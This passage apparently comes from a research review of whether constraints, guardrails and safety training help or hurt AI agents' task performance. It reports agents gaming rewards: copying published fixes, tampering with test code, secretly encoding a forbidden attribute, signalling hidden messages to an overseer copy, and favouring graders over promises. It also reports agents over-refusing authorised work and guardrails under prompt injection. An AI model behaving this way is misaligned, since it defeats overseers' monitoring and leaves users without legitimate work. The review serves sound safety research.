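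In a coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then earned reward for code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the task. Over ten runs each, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

Both agents received the same rewards for each step, so the gain did not come from extra information about the task. But the starting point was artificial. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues made room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions.

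In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in its word choice, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions were more accurate than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA agent was less accurate, doing about as well as an agent without that information could. This counts as an improvement only because the designers wanted decisions that ignored nationality.

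The benefit depends on where the overseer's judgement comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the agent learned to send hidden signals to that copy. MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. And it can rule out excellent plans that the overseer doesn't understand. For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

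Learned approval may be too restrictive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated a third MONA experiment, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole and can earn extra reward by blocking the camera that watches it. Agents trained with a learned approval signal didn't optimise enough. The paper leaves open whether training for about a million steps, as in the original work, would restore their performance or bring back the camera blocking.

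### Overrated actions in recorded data

An agent can optimize an inaccurate score even when its goal is specified correctly. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and results and can't try actions itself. It estimates the value of each action from the records and chooses the one with the highest estimate, which is often an action with few records and a lucky result.

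Suppose the records contain thousands of examples of one common action, worth 5 points, and one example each of 100 rare actions, each worth 3 points. If single results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, the luckiest rare action will appear to be worth about 8. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose that one and earn 3, while an agent that must stay close to the recorded behaviour will choose the common action and earn 5.

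The errors also spread in tasks with several steps. An action's estimated value includes the estimated value of what follows it, so overrating one action also inflates the estimates for every action that leads to it.

An agent that could act would try the rare action, earn 3 points and correct its estimate. With a flawed proxy, trying the action doesn't help, because the proxy rewards it every time. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the same distinction between offline learning, where the data cover too few situations, and their setting, where the reward is wrong. In offline learning, the restriction becomes less necessary with more data, just as agents that planned with a learned model benefited from longer horizons when they had more samples.

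RLHF has elements of both problems, because the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) treats RLHF as offline learning and attributes over-optimisation to answers outside the data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. It proposes training the chatbot against a deliberately unfavourable reward model. In practice, continuing to train the chatbot to imitate good example answers has this effect. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar, earlier theoretical result that a policy trained on plain estimates of the reward can fail where one trained on cautious estimates succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant answers.

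Caution can hurt performance here too. If one of the 100 rare actions were really worth 9 points, an agent confined to the common action would never discover it.

### Shortcuts in coding tasks

Coding agents usually train on automated tests, which are a proxy for solving the problem. Many training tasks come from real software projects whose bugs people fixed long ago. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model report, describes agents that found the published fix and copied it instead of repairing the code themselves. Copying the fix can raise the training score without making the agent better at programming.

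*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the best evidence that preventing such shortcuts raises true success. The team, which develops the Qwen language models, added an automated judge to its training to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests didn't match the instructions. It also added a monitoring system to track the agent's actions during each attempt. The results cover three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

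| | Before | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed by using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Total (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The measured pass rate fell by nearly 8 percentage points while the rate of honest solutions rose by 20, assuming both rates are shares of all tasks. Someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the changes made the agent worse.

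Some of the gain probably came from the better tasks rather than the monitoring. In a separate test, removing the bad tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and left them about the same on a third. Training an agent with monitoring on the unfiltered tasks would show how much each change contributed.

Not every shortcut earns a reward, so a ban may prevent little. The Qwen Team removed later fixes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where tasks didn't require it. It then checked how often attempts on the training tasks passed when the agent behaved suspiciously.

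| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Attempts passed more often than average only when the agent looked for someone else's solution. The low pass rate of tampering attempts doesn't prove that tampering is useless, because agents may tamper mostly when they are already stuck. But training probably rewards copying much more strongly than tampering, so a monitor that caught tampering and missed copying would do little to protect the training signal.

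Training that rewards cheating can improve real skill. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models trained in coding environments that rewarded exploits. The researchers evaluated them on two benchmarks after correcting tests that contradicted the instructions, so that honest solutions could pass. The training had improved the models' performance on one benchmark and worsened it on the other. Evidently, some of what an agent learns while cheating is useful programming, so preventing the cheating doesn't guarantee a better programmer.

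### Does current training still produce the problem?

Better reward models and tests reduce the need for constraints, but the models being trained also get better at finding the remaining flaws. Gao and colleagues found little evidence of this in 2022, when a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. They warned that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the reward, which their own models could not do.

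Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue its grader's approval in particular. This is hard to observe because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. To create a conflict between them, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed.

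They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
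| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, rather than to any instructions it had read about.

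The o3 versions had no safety training, so they don't show how a released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues also review signs of the same tendency in newer models. METR, an independent evaluator, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

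Smaller models also learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a task they could cheat at. When the trained models then attempted a different set of programming problems, 10% to 14% of their answers that passed the visible tests were cheats.

How much a model learns to cheat depends on whether its training tasks allow cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, one model cheated on 52% of problems in a coding benchmark after training that rewarded exploits, but on 0.5% after ordinary coding practice. For a second model, the rates were 13% and 6.4%.

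Choosing a constraint is also harder when the model tracks its grader. If the reward penalises every shortcut designers detect, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by hiding them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training an agent against a monitor can make its misbehaviour harder to detect. Their loan experiment is only weak evidence for this, since the ordinary agent hid the applicant's nationality even when a programming error rewarded open mentions of it.

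Designers can instead remove the shortcut, for example by deleting the published fix from a project's history. The agent then gains nothing by looking there, whatever it believes about the grader. But this only works for shortcuts that someone has thought of, and the Qwen Team found that its agents still looked for solutions elsewhere after it had cleaned up their environments.

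## Do guardrails help language-model agents finish their tasks?

Most of the constraints described so far shape what an agent learns. A guardrail usually checks a language model that is already trained, so it can't speed up learning or correct a flawed reward, but it can change how many tasks the agent finishes. Completion has risen most when someone was attacking the agent or when the agent kept refusing legitimate work. Agents that weren't under attack have mostly finished about as many tasks with guardrails as without them, or fewer.

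### What a guardrail does at each step

An agent that calls tools works in a loop. It writes a short plan, names a tool and its inputs, and reads the result before planning the next step. To pay a bill, it might open a file, find the amount and the account number, and call a payment tool.

A guardrail checks an agent's proposed tool call before it runs. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the guardrail model TS-Guard receives the user's request, the task history, the proposed call and descriptions of the tools. It writes a brief analysis, judges whether the user's request is harmful and whether an attack prompted the call, and gives a safety rating. Other guardrails apply fixed rules. The one in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks, for example, that an order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange proposed.

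After an alarm, a stopping design ends the task. An advisory design holds back the call, gives the agent the guardrail's comments and lets it revise its plan. (The safety filters on robots did neither, since they chose the replacement action themselves.)

The difference matters most under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent work for the attacker. If the file with the bill contains planted instructions, stopping the agent protects the user's money but leaves the bill unpaid. An agent that gets advice instead can ignore the planted instructions and pay the bill.

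### Stopping and advising under attack

Mou and colleagues compared the two designs on two prompt-injection benchmarks, using agents built from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, both now old models. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten fields, such as finance and medicine, and places the attacker's text either in the user's message (direct injection) or in a tool's output (indirect injection). All figures in the table are percentages, and completion refers to the user's own tasks.

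| Test | Attacks succeeding, no guardrail | Attacks succeeding, advice | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, stopping | Completion, advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16 | 1.16 | 26.87 | 20.79 | 42.78 |
| GPT-4o, ASB direct | 82.25 | 6.76 | 12.50 | 2.75 | 18.87 |
| GPT-4o, ASB indirect | 80.00 | 6.19 | 48.00 | 46.63 | 49.01 |
| Qwen2.5, AgentDojo | 17.59 | 1.79 | 42.57 | 36.46 | 42.72 |
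| Qwen2.5, ASB direct | 95.25 | 7.25 | 18.75 | 4.00 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5, ASB indirect | 86.50 | 7.00 | 52.25 | 50.00 | 58.12 |

Stopping the agent lowered task completion in all six tests, while giving it advice raised completion in all six, though by about a point or less in two of them. Another table in the paper gives 41.72% for Qwen2.5 with advice on AgentDojo, which would make that result a small loss. Both designs used TS-Guard to detect danger, but the stopping system also screened inputs with a separate filter, so the difference in completion may not be due only to stopping versus advice.

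The paper's abstract reports that harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average and that completion of benign tasks rose by about 10%. The 65% matches the average drop in attack success across the six tests if read as percentage points; the relative drop is 93%. Completion rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points, a fifth of the level without guardrails, so it is unclear where the 10% comes from.

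Advice helped only when the guardrail model was accurate. Mou and colleagues also ran the advisory design with two other guardrail models, ShieldAgent and Safiron, and in all six tests the agents completed less than with no guardrail. False alarms are a likely reason. In recorded AgentDojo runs, ShieldAgent caught 97% of the unsafe calls, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 54% of the safe ones. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls and, by the same calculation, flagged about 7% of the safe ones.

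### Recovery is not improvement

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested an advisory system called TRIAD on four newer agents. TRIAD's guardrail model can let a call proceed, ask the agent to update its plan, or have it refuse the task. The agent can revise a plan up to three times. The researchers intended "update" for tasks that are legitimate apart from the attacker's instructions, and "refuse" for requests that are harmful in themselves.

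Their ASB attacks also told the agent not to use any other tools, so an agent that obeyed was unlikely to finish the user's task. These are the results for indirect injection, in percent:

| Agent | Attacks succeeding, no guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, TRIAD | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.49 | 1.57 | 61.59 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.72 | 36.39 | 81.25 | 44.9 |
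| Kimi K2.5 | 60.17 | 57.72 | 75.14 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.43 | 70.42 | 72.75 | 2.3 |

The guardrail helped more when the attack succeeded more often, and the same pattern appears within a single model. Direct injection succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 72% of cases, and TRIAD raised the model's task completion under that attack from 36.3% to 72.4%. With TRIAD, GPT-5.1 completed almost the same share of its tasks under both kinds of attack, as we would expect if the guardrail mainly undid the damage from the attacks.

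A made-up example shows why we can infer little from such a gain about an undisturbed agent. Suppose the agent normally finishes 80% of its tasks, an attack diverts it half the time, and a diverted agent never finishes. The guardrail returns four in five diverted agents to their tasks, but its false alarms spoil one in twenty of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished.

| | No guardrail | Guardrail |
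| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task attacked | 40% | 68.4% |
| No attacks | 80% | 76% |

The guardrail raises task completion by 28.4 percentage points under attack and lowers it by 4 points when there is no attack, so it raises average completion only if attackers target more than about one task in eight. A perfect guardrail that returned every diverted agent to its task and raised no false alarms would only restore completion to 80%.

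Completion could rise above that level if the guardrail's comments also corrected ordinary mistakes. This is possible in principle, because a guardrail is often a second model and may detect things the agent misses. But testing for this benefit requires runs without an attack. Mou and colleagues report no such runs for their guarded agents, but Sun and colleagues do, using the harmless half of AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with similar benign ones. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

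| Agent | Score, no guardrail | Score, TRIAD | Tasks refused, TRIAD | Score on attempted tasks, no guardrail | Score on attempted tasks, TRIAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.33 | 72.53 | 17.05% | 87.00 | 85.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.14 | 79.19 | 19.32% | 92.10 | 91.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.14 | 77.40 | 12.50% | 86.14 | 85.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.44 | 74.07 | 13.64% | 85.43 | 82.94 |

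TRIAD lowered all four scores, by 11 points on average. Most of the loss came from guarded agents refusing tasks, whereas unguarded agents refused at most 4% of them. On the tasks they attempted, guarded agents scored slightly lower than unguarded ones, so there is no sign that the comments improved ordinary work. These tasks resemble harmful ones and probably cause more false alarms than everyday requests would. On ASB's 51 ordinary tasks with the attacks removed, agents did nearly as well with TRIAD as without it.

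Sun and colleagues also reran ToolSafe's advisory system on some of the newer agents. Under indirect injection, it cut Kimi K2.5's task completion from 57.7% to 10.1%, the opposite of the original finding. The software may partly explain the drop, because ToolSafe reads tool calls from plain text, and its parser missed so many of GPT-5.1's calls that Sun and colleagues left that agent out of the comparison. But when they put TS-Guard into TRIAD's software, Kimi K2.5 still completed only 30.6% of tasks and refused 37.3%. ToolSafe's gains may therefore not carry over to other agents.

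### Guardrails without an attack

Other tests on harmless tasks also suggest that guardrails lower completion rates mainly through false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. On safe tasks, completion was closely tied to each guardrail's false-alarm rate. When one guardrail received the agent's camera image as well as the text, false alarms fell from 26.8% to 18.1% and completion rose from 45.2% to 50.7%. With the guardrail that interfered least, the agent completed 59.2% of safe tasks, still below the 61.9% it completed without a guardrail.

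Guardrails on coding agents can also interrupt legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that learned its rules from earlier runs in which an agent misbehaved. Reviewers compared 300 runs with and without it. In 129 runs the guardrail prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of those the agent still did all the legitimate work. But 55 runs lost some legitimate work, often because the agent gave up after an alarm when it could have continued safely.

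Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, found no measurable cost from checking tool calls. They work for Responsible AI Labs, the company that makes the system. They ran 400 scenarios on four models under each of four conditions, or 6,400 runs in all. With no guardrail, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe call. Checking calls before execution reduced that to 7.7%, and also letting the agent revise its plan reduced it to 7.1%. Task completion was 70.2% with no guardrail, 70.8% with checks and 71.3% with checks and revision. (A figure caption in the paper puts completion at 34% to 38%, which contradicts the text.)

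The one-point increase in completion could easily be due to chance. Agents tried to revise a plan only 31 times in 1,600 runs, so revision could hardly have changed the overall rate. The low rate of false alarms, around 2%, probably explains why the checks did so little to hinder completion.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail. Completion fell to 68.9% when a guardrail blocked forbidden calls and returned only a message that the call had not run. It was 70.9% when the message also identified the broken rule and gave a hint. Four of the five models did better with the hints than without them, but the largest model did worse. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

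In another test, Sankar and colleagues' guardrail let agents read records but not change them. The agents completed 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1% without the guardrail. Their completion rate stayed the same in telecoms, where the tasks didn't require changing records.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) is the main counterexample. They enforced the written policies of three benchmarks, including τ²-bench, with simple checks in the software around the agent. Task completion stayed the same or rose, and they don't present this as recovery from an attack. One explanation they offer is that a blocked call gives the agent clear feedback, so it tries again instead of finishing with a wrong result.

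A guardrail may raise an agent's task score partly because the score already counts violations as failures. For example, an airline agent may cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. If the benchmark compares the final bookings with the correct ones, that mistake also fails the task. A check that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance to get the bookings right.

This could also explain why Sankar and colleagues saw no gain on the same benchmark. Hong and colleagues found that agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions. A replay of Sankar and colleagues' unguarded runs found 33 forbidden calls that had changed the records, in 28 conversations across all five models, so there were few failures for a guardrail to repair.

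### Agents that refuse too much

An undisturbed agent can also fall short because it mistakes legitimate work for something harmful. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AGENTBOUNDARY* with 1,000 sets of four tasks. The tasks in each set use the same tools and a similar workflow, but one is plainly harmless, one sounds risky but is authorised, one sounds routine but is unauthorised, and one is openly harmful. For example, adding a "fabricated" invoice to an isolated test copy of a budget is fine, whereas "adjusting" an invoice in a company's real accounts before an audit is fraud.

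GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the routine-sounding unauthorised tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the risky-sounding authorised ones. Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main cause of such failures, because an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, while the original completed 37.1%. But the uncensored version handled only 66.4% of the unauthorised tasks safely, compared with 97.4% for the original.

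Yang and colleagues correct the agent's reasoning before it chooses an action, which is earlier than a check on tool calls. A separate model, Qwen3-14B, reads the agent's current reasoning and rewrites it if necessary. They trained this model to leave sound reasoning alone, to redirect reasoning that leads towards harm, and to get the agent to resume authorised work after a mistaken refusal. The training tasks came from different sets than the test tasks.

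They tried it on nine models, plus GPT-5.5 running in an agent program called OpenClaw. Completion of the risky-sounding authorised tasks rose in all ten configurations, by 6.0 to 31.9 percentage points, with an average of 18.2. Safety on the routine-sounding unauthorised tasks held steady or improved in eight, and rose by 5.4 points on average. But GPT-5.5's safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

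Overall utility also rose in all ten configurations, although this measure counts safely refusing a harmful request as a success. If the four kinds of task carry equal weight, the risky-sounding tasks account for 2.4 of Kimi K3's 2.8-point gain. For Qwen3.8-27B they account for more than the whole gain, so its combined results on the other three kinds got slightly worse. In these two cases the rewriter corrected excessive caution but did little for the agent's other work. The gains were broader for some weaker agents, including SmolLM3-3B, perhaps because a 14-billion-parameter model was helping a 3-billion-parameter one.

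So AgentBoundary's gain is also a kind of recovery, because the rewriter restores some of the performance that the models lost, probably in part because of their own safety training.

### A second round of thought

The rewriter also reviews the agent's reasoning, which might help even without any training in what to permit. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues ran four models with the rewriter before its training. They also tested GuardAgent, which generates a program that checks the agent's tool calls. In each cell, the first number is completion of authorised tasks that sound risky, and the second is safety on unauthorised tasks that sound routine, both in percent.

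| Agent | Alone | Untrained rewriter | Trained rewriter | GuardAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 / 99.5 | 46.7 / 87.6 | 57.8 / 99.5 | 18.2 / 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6 / 91.2 | 56.4 / 89.7 | 58.9 / 95.9 | 36.4 / 98.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7 / 87.2 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 55.6 / 97.0 | 26.0 / 94.6 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5 / 83.5 | 41.9 / 83.9 | 50.8 / 94.1 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

The untrained rewriter produced 59% of the trained rewriter's average gain in completion. Better thinking may not explain all of that gain, because GPT-5.5 also became less safe with the untrained rewriter. A second model that refuses less often than the agent could raise completion by overriding the agent's refusals, including the correct ones. Training the rewriter restored GPT-5.5's safety and raised its completion further, so what the rewriter learned about permitted actions clearly mattered too.

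GuardAgent made all four agents safer on the unauthorised tasks, but they completed fewer of the authorised ones than with the untrained rewriter. Three of the four also completed fewer than they did alone, though Gemini's drop was only 0.2 points. A check on tool calls cannot correct an agent that has already decided not to act.

### What the comments contribute

When an agent is under attack, the content of the guardrail's comments affects how often it completes its task. Mou and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5 agent either TS-Guard's full output or only its safety rating. Under indirect injection on ASB, completion was 52.25% with no guardrail, 52.45% with the rating alone and 58.12% with the full output. The rating alone reduced successful attacks from 86.5% to 26.0%, but it didn't help the agent finish the user's task. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026)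 deliberately corrupts the comments.

The advisory guardrail may help largely by reminding the agent what the user wanted. Mou and colleagues also tested a prompt that repeats the user's request, without a guardrail. This raised GPT-4o's completion from 12.5% to 28.1% in the direct-injection test, more than the advisory guardrail did, even though 66% of the attacks still succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar result on AgentDojo, where repeating the request raised GPT-4o's completion under attack from 60.9% to 69.9%, though it didn't help every model.

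Step counts are further evidence that advice works by returning the agent to its task. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o averaged 6.4 steps per task without the guardrail and 3.8 with it. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to steps the agent wasted pursuing the attacker's goal when it had no guardrail. They also suggest that the guardrail's comments make the agent less certain and so more willing to explore safer options. The Qwen2.5 agent's word choices did become less predictable after a warning, but that alone doesn't show that exploration helped it finish its tasks.

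TRIAD's comments include direct help with the task. They restate the user's goal, and when they ask the agent to update its plan, they can also list the tools it has already used and suggest trying a different one. An ASB task typically requires at least two tools, so this hint is useful whether or not there is an attack. Sun and colleagues don't test the hint separately from the safety advice.

Task completion also depended on how readily the guardrail refused. Training TRIAD's guardrail model cut the share of tasks that agents refused from 53% to 16% and raised the share they completed from 27% to 73%, though the model then let through 7.8% of indirect attacks, up from 5.4%. The guardrail's comments also slowed the agents. Qwen3-32B took 1.9 seconds per step on its own and 7.0 seconds with TRIAD.

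Rewriting an agent's output is riskier than commenting on it. In a separate experiment with written answers, Verma and colleagues tried to repair 426 answers that had failed their checks. When a safety-tuned model on the company's server rewrote them, 96.9% met the full standard, but their average usefulness fell by 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When the original model revised its own answers using the guardrail's comments, 60.3% met the standard and usefulness was 4.78. When it tried again without comments, 49.1% met the standard and usefulness was 4.74, which is not significantly different from 4.78. The comments therefore helped more answers pass the checks but didn't make them measurably more useful.

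Some attacks remove information the agent needs, so a guardrail's advice cannhelp it finish the task. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's text replaced the contents of the bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. Even if the agent recognised and ignored the attack, it would not know whom to pay or how much.

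## Does safety training make a model more or less capable?

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can also affect its ordinary work, because safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model uses the same weights to do arithmetic, write code and operate software. A guardrail leaves the model itself unchanged, so removing it restores the original agent.

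Since 2025, researchers have mostly found that training a reasoning model on refusals alone makes it worse at ordinary tasks, sometimes drastically. Methods that also protect or train ordinary skills have cut the average loss to about a point on standard tests. In one controlled comparison, training on safety examples raised task performance, but those particular examples did little to stop attacks.

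### The alignment tax in early chatbots

Researchers call the performance lost to safety measures an alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) as the first study of it. Askell's team found that mild measures, such as a prompt showing the model how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant talks, did not reduce the performance of large models.

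*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that training on people's preferences lowered small models' scores on standard language tests. Larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher than before without worked examples and about the same with them. But the training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the two goals often conflicted, so the gain may have had nothing to do with safety.

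*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a negative tax, meaning that a safer method also performed better. The researchers trained two reward models to pick the best of many solutions to a maths problem. One learned only from whether final answers were correct, and the other from people's judgements of each step. The step-by-step model picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the other. The researchers considered step-by-step training safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, rather than any reasoning that reaches the right answer. But the step-by-step labels also carried more information about mathematics, and the experiment didn't train any model to avoid harm.

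### What a thousand refusals cost

The tax became much more visible in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of how developers make these models, in which a model first learns to reason and then learns to be safe. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses.

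They tried two sets of responses. Each DirectRefusal response consists of a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain responses contain long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two maths tests and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

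| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.67 | 65.20 | 40.40 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 91.60 | 58.59 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 48.80 | 35.35 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 87.40 | 51.52 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight processors and erased everything the model had gained from learning to reason. It then scored 8 points below the ordinary Qwen model, though it was also much safer. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and halved the share of harmful answers. The SafeChain paper had reported improvements in some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests.

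Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal on GPQA, the only reasoning benchmark they were tested on. One of them, LIMO, lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer. It gave harmful answers to 29.5% of the safety test questions before the training and 30.5% after.

The experiment doesn't show that learning to refuse caused the loss of capability. A model trained on 1,000 examples with very little reasoning may also reason less about maths. Training on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would test this. The smaller loss with SafeChain fits this explanation, but SafeChain also removed much less of the harm, so the two datasets differ in more than reasoning length.

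### Safety examples in the model's own words

Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of the third model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspected that its score fell less because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. Training should change a model less when the text resembles its own output.

In February 2026, Xie and colleagues tested this idea by having s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, reword the reasoning and answer in each of its safety training examples. They kept the original text if the new version was too long or if the model had commented on the instructions instead of following them. They then trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the reworded ones. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and responded safely to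 an average of 38.3% of harmful requests across three safety tests.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording reduced the loss from 39 points to 9 and lowered safety by only about 3 points. Both copies learned to refuse, so most of the original loss can't have been necessary for learning to refuse. Part of the improvement may come from replacing the short, fixed thought with something more like real reasoning, which would also fit Huang and colleagues' results.

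Even with rewording, the model lost 9 to 16 points, depending on the dataset. The benefit of rewording was also small for STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful reasoning about safety policies.

Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. Adding more examples in the original wording moved the model further from its starting point and lowered its reasoning scores more. Raising the share of reworded examples had the opposite effect. Developers who train on thousands of refusals may therefore be giving up a lot of reasoning ability for little extra safety.

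### Protecting ordinary skills during training

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on text it has written itself. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) used it for safety training. After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model answers harmful questions, and another language model grades its reasoning and answers. The same training also includes maths, coding and general knowledge problems.

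SAVeR² also corrects each training step so that safety doesn't interfere with reasoning. Let g_r be the change to the weights that would most improve reasoning on the current practice problems, and let g_s be the change that would most improve safety. A small step of size η in the safety direction changes the reasoning score by about

η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the two directions conflict. In that case, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

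corrected g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose a model has only two weights, with reasoning gradient g_r = (1, 0) and safety gradient g_s = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, so a safety step would hurt reasoning. The corrected direction is (0, 2), which has no immediate effect on reasoning because it does not change the first weight. Safety still improves, but at four-fifths of the original rate.

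The correction is exact only for very small steps. The proven limit on the total loss grows with the square of the step sizes, so large steps can still do damage. The correction also protects only the skills that the practice problems exercise.

The tests of SAVeR² used three distilled DeepSeek models. The figures for ordinary skills are averages across two maths tests, two coding tests and one general knowledge test.

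| Model size | Ordinary skills before | Ordinary skills after | Safety before | Safety after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 60.80 | 94.28 |

The paper lists the largest model's initial safety score as 65.80, but that model's eight safety results average 60.80. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on the knowledge test.

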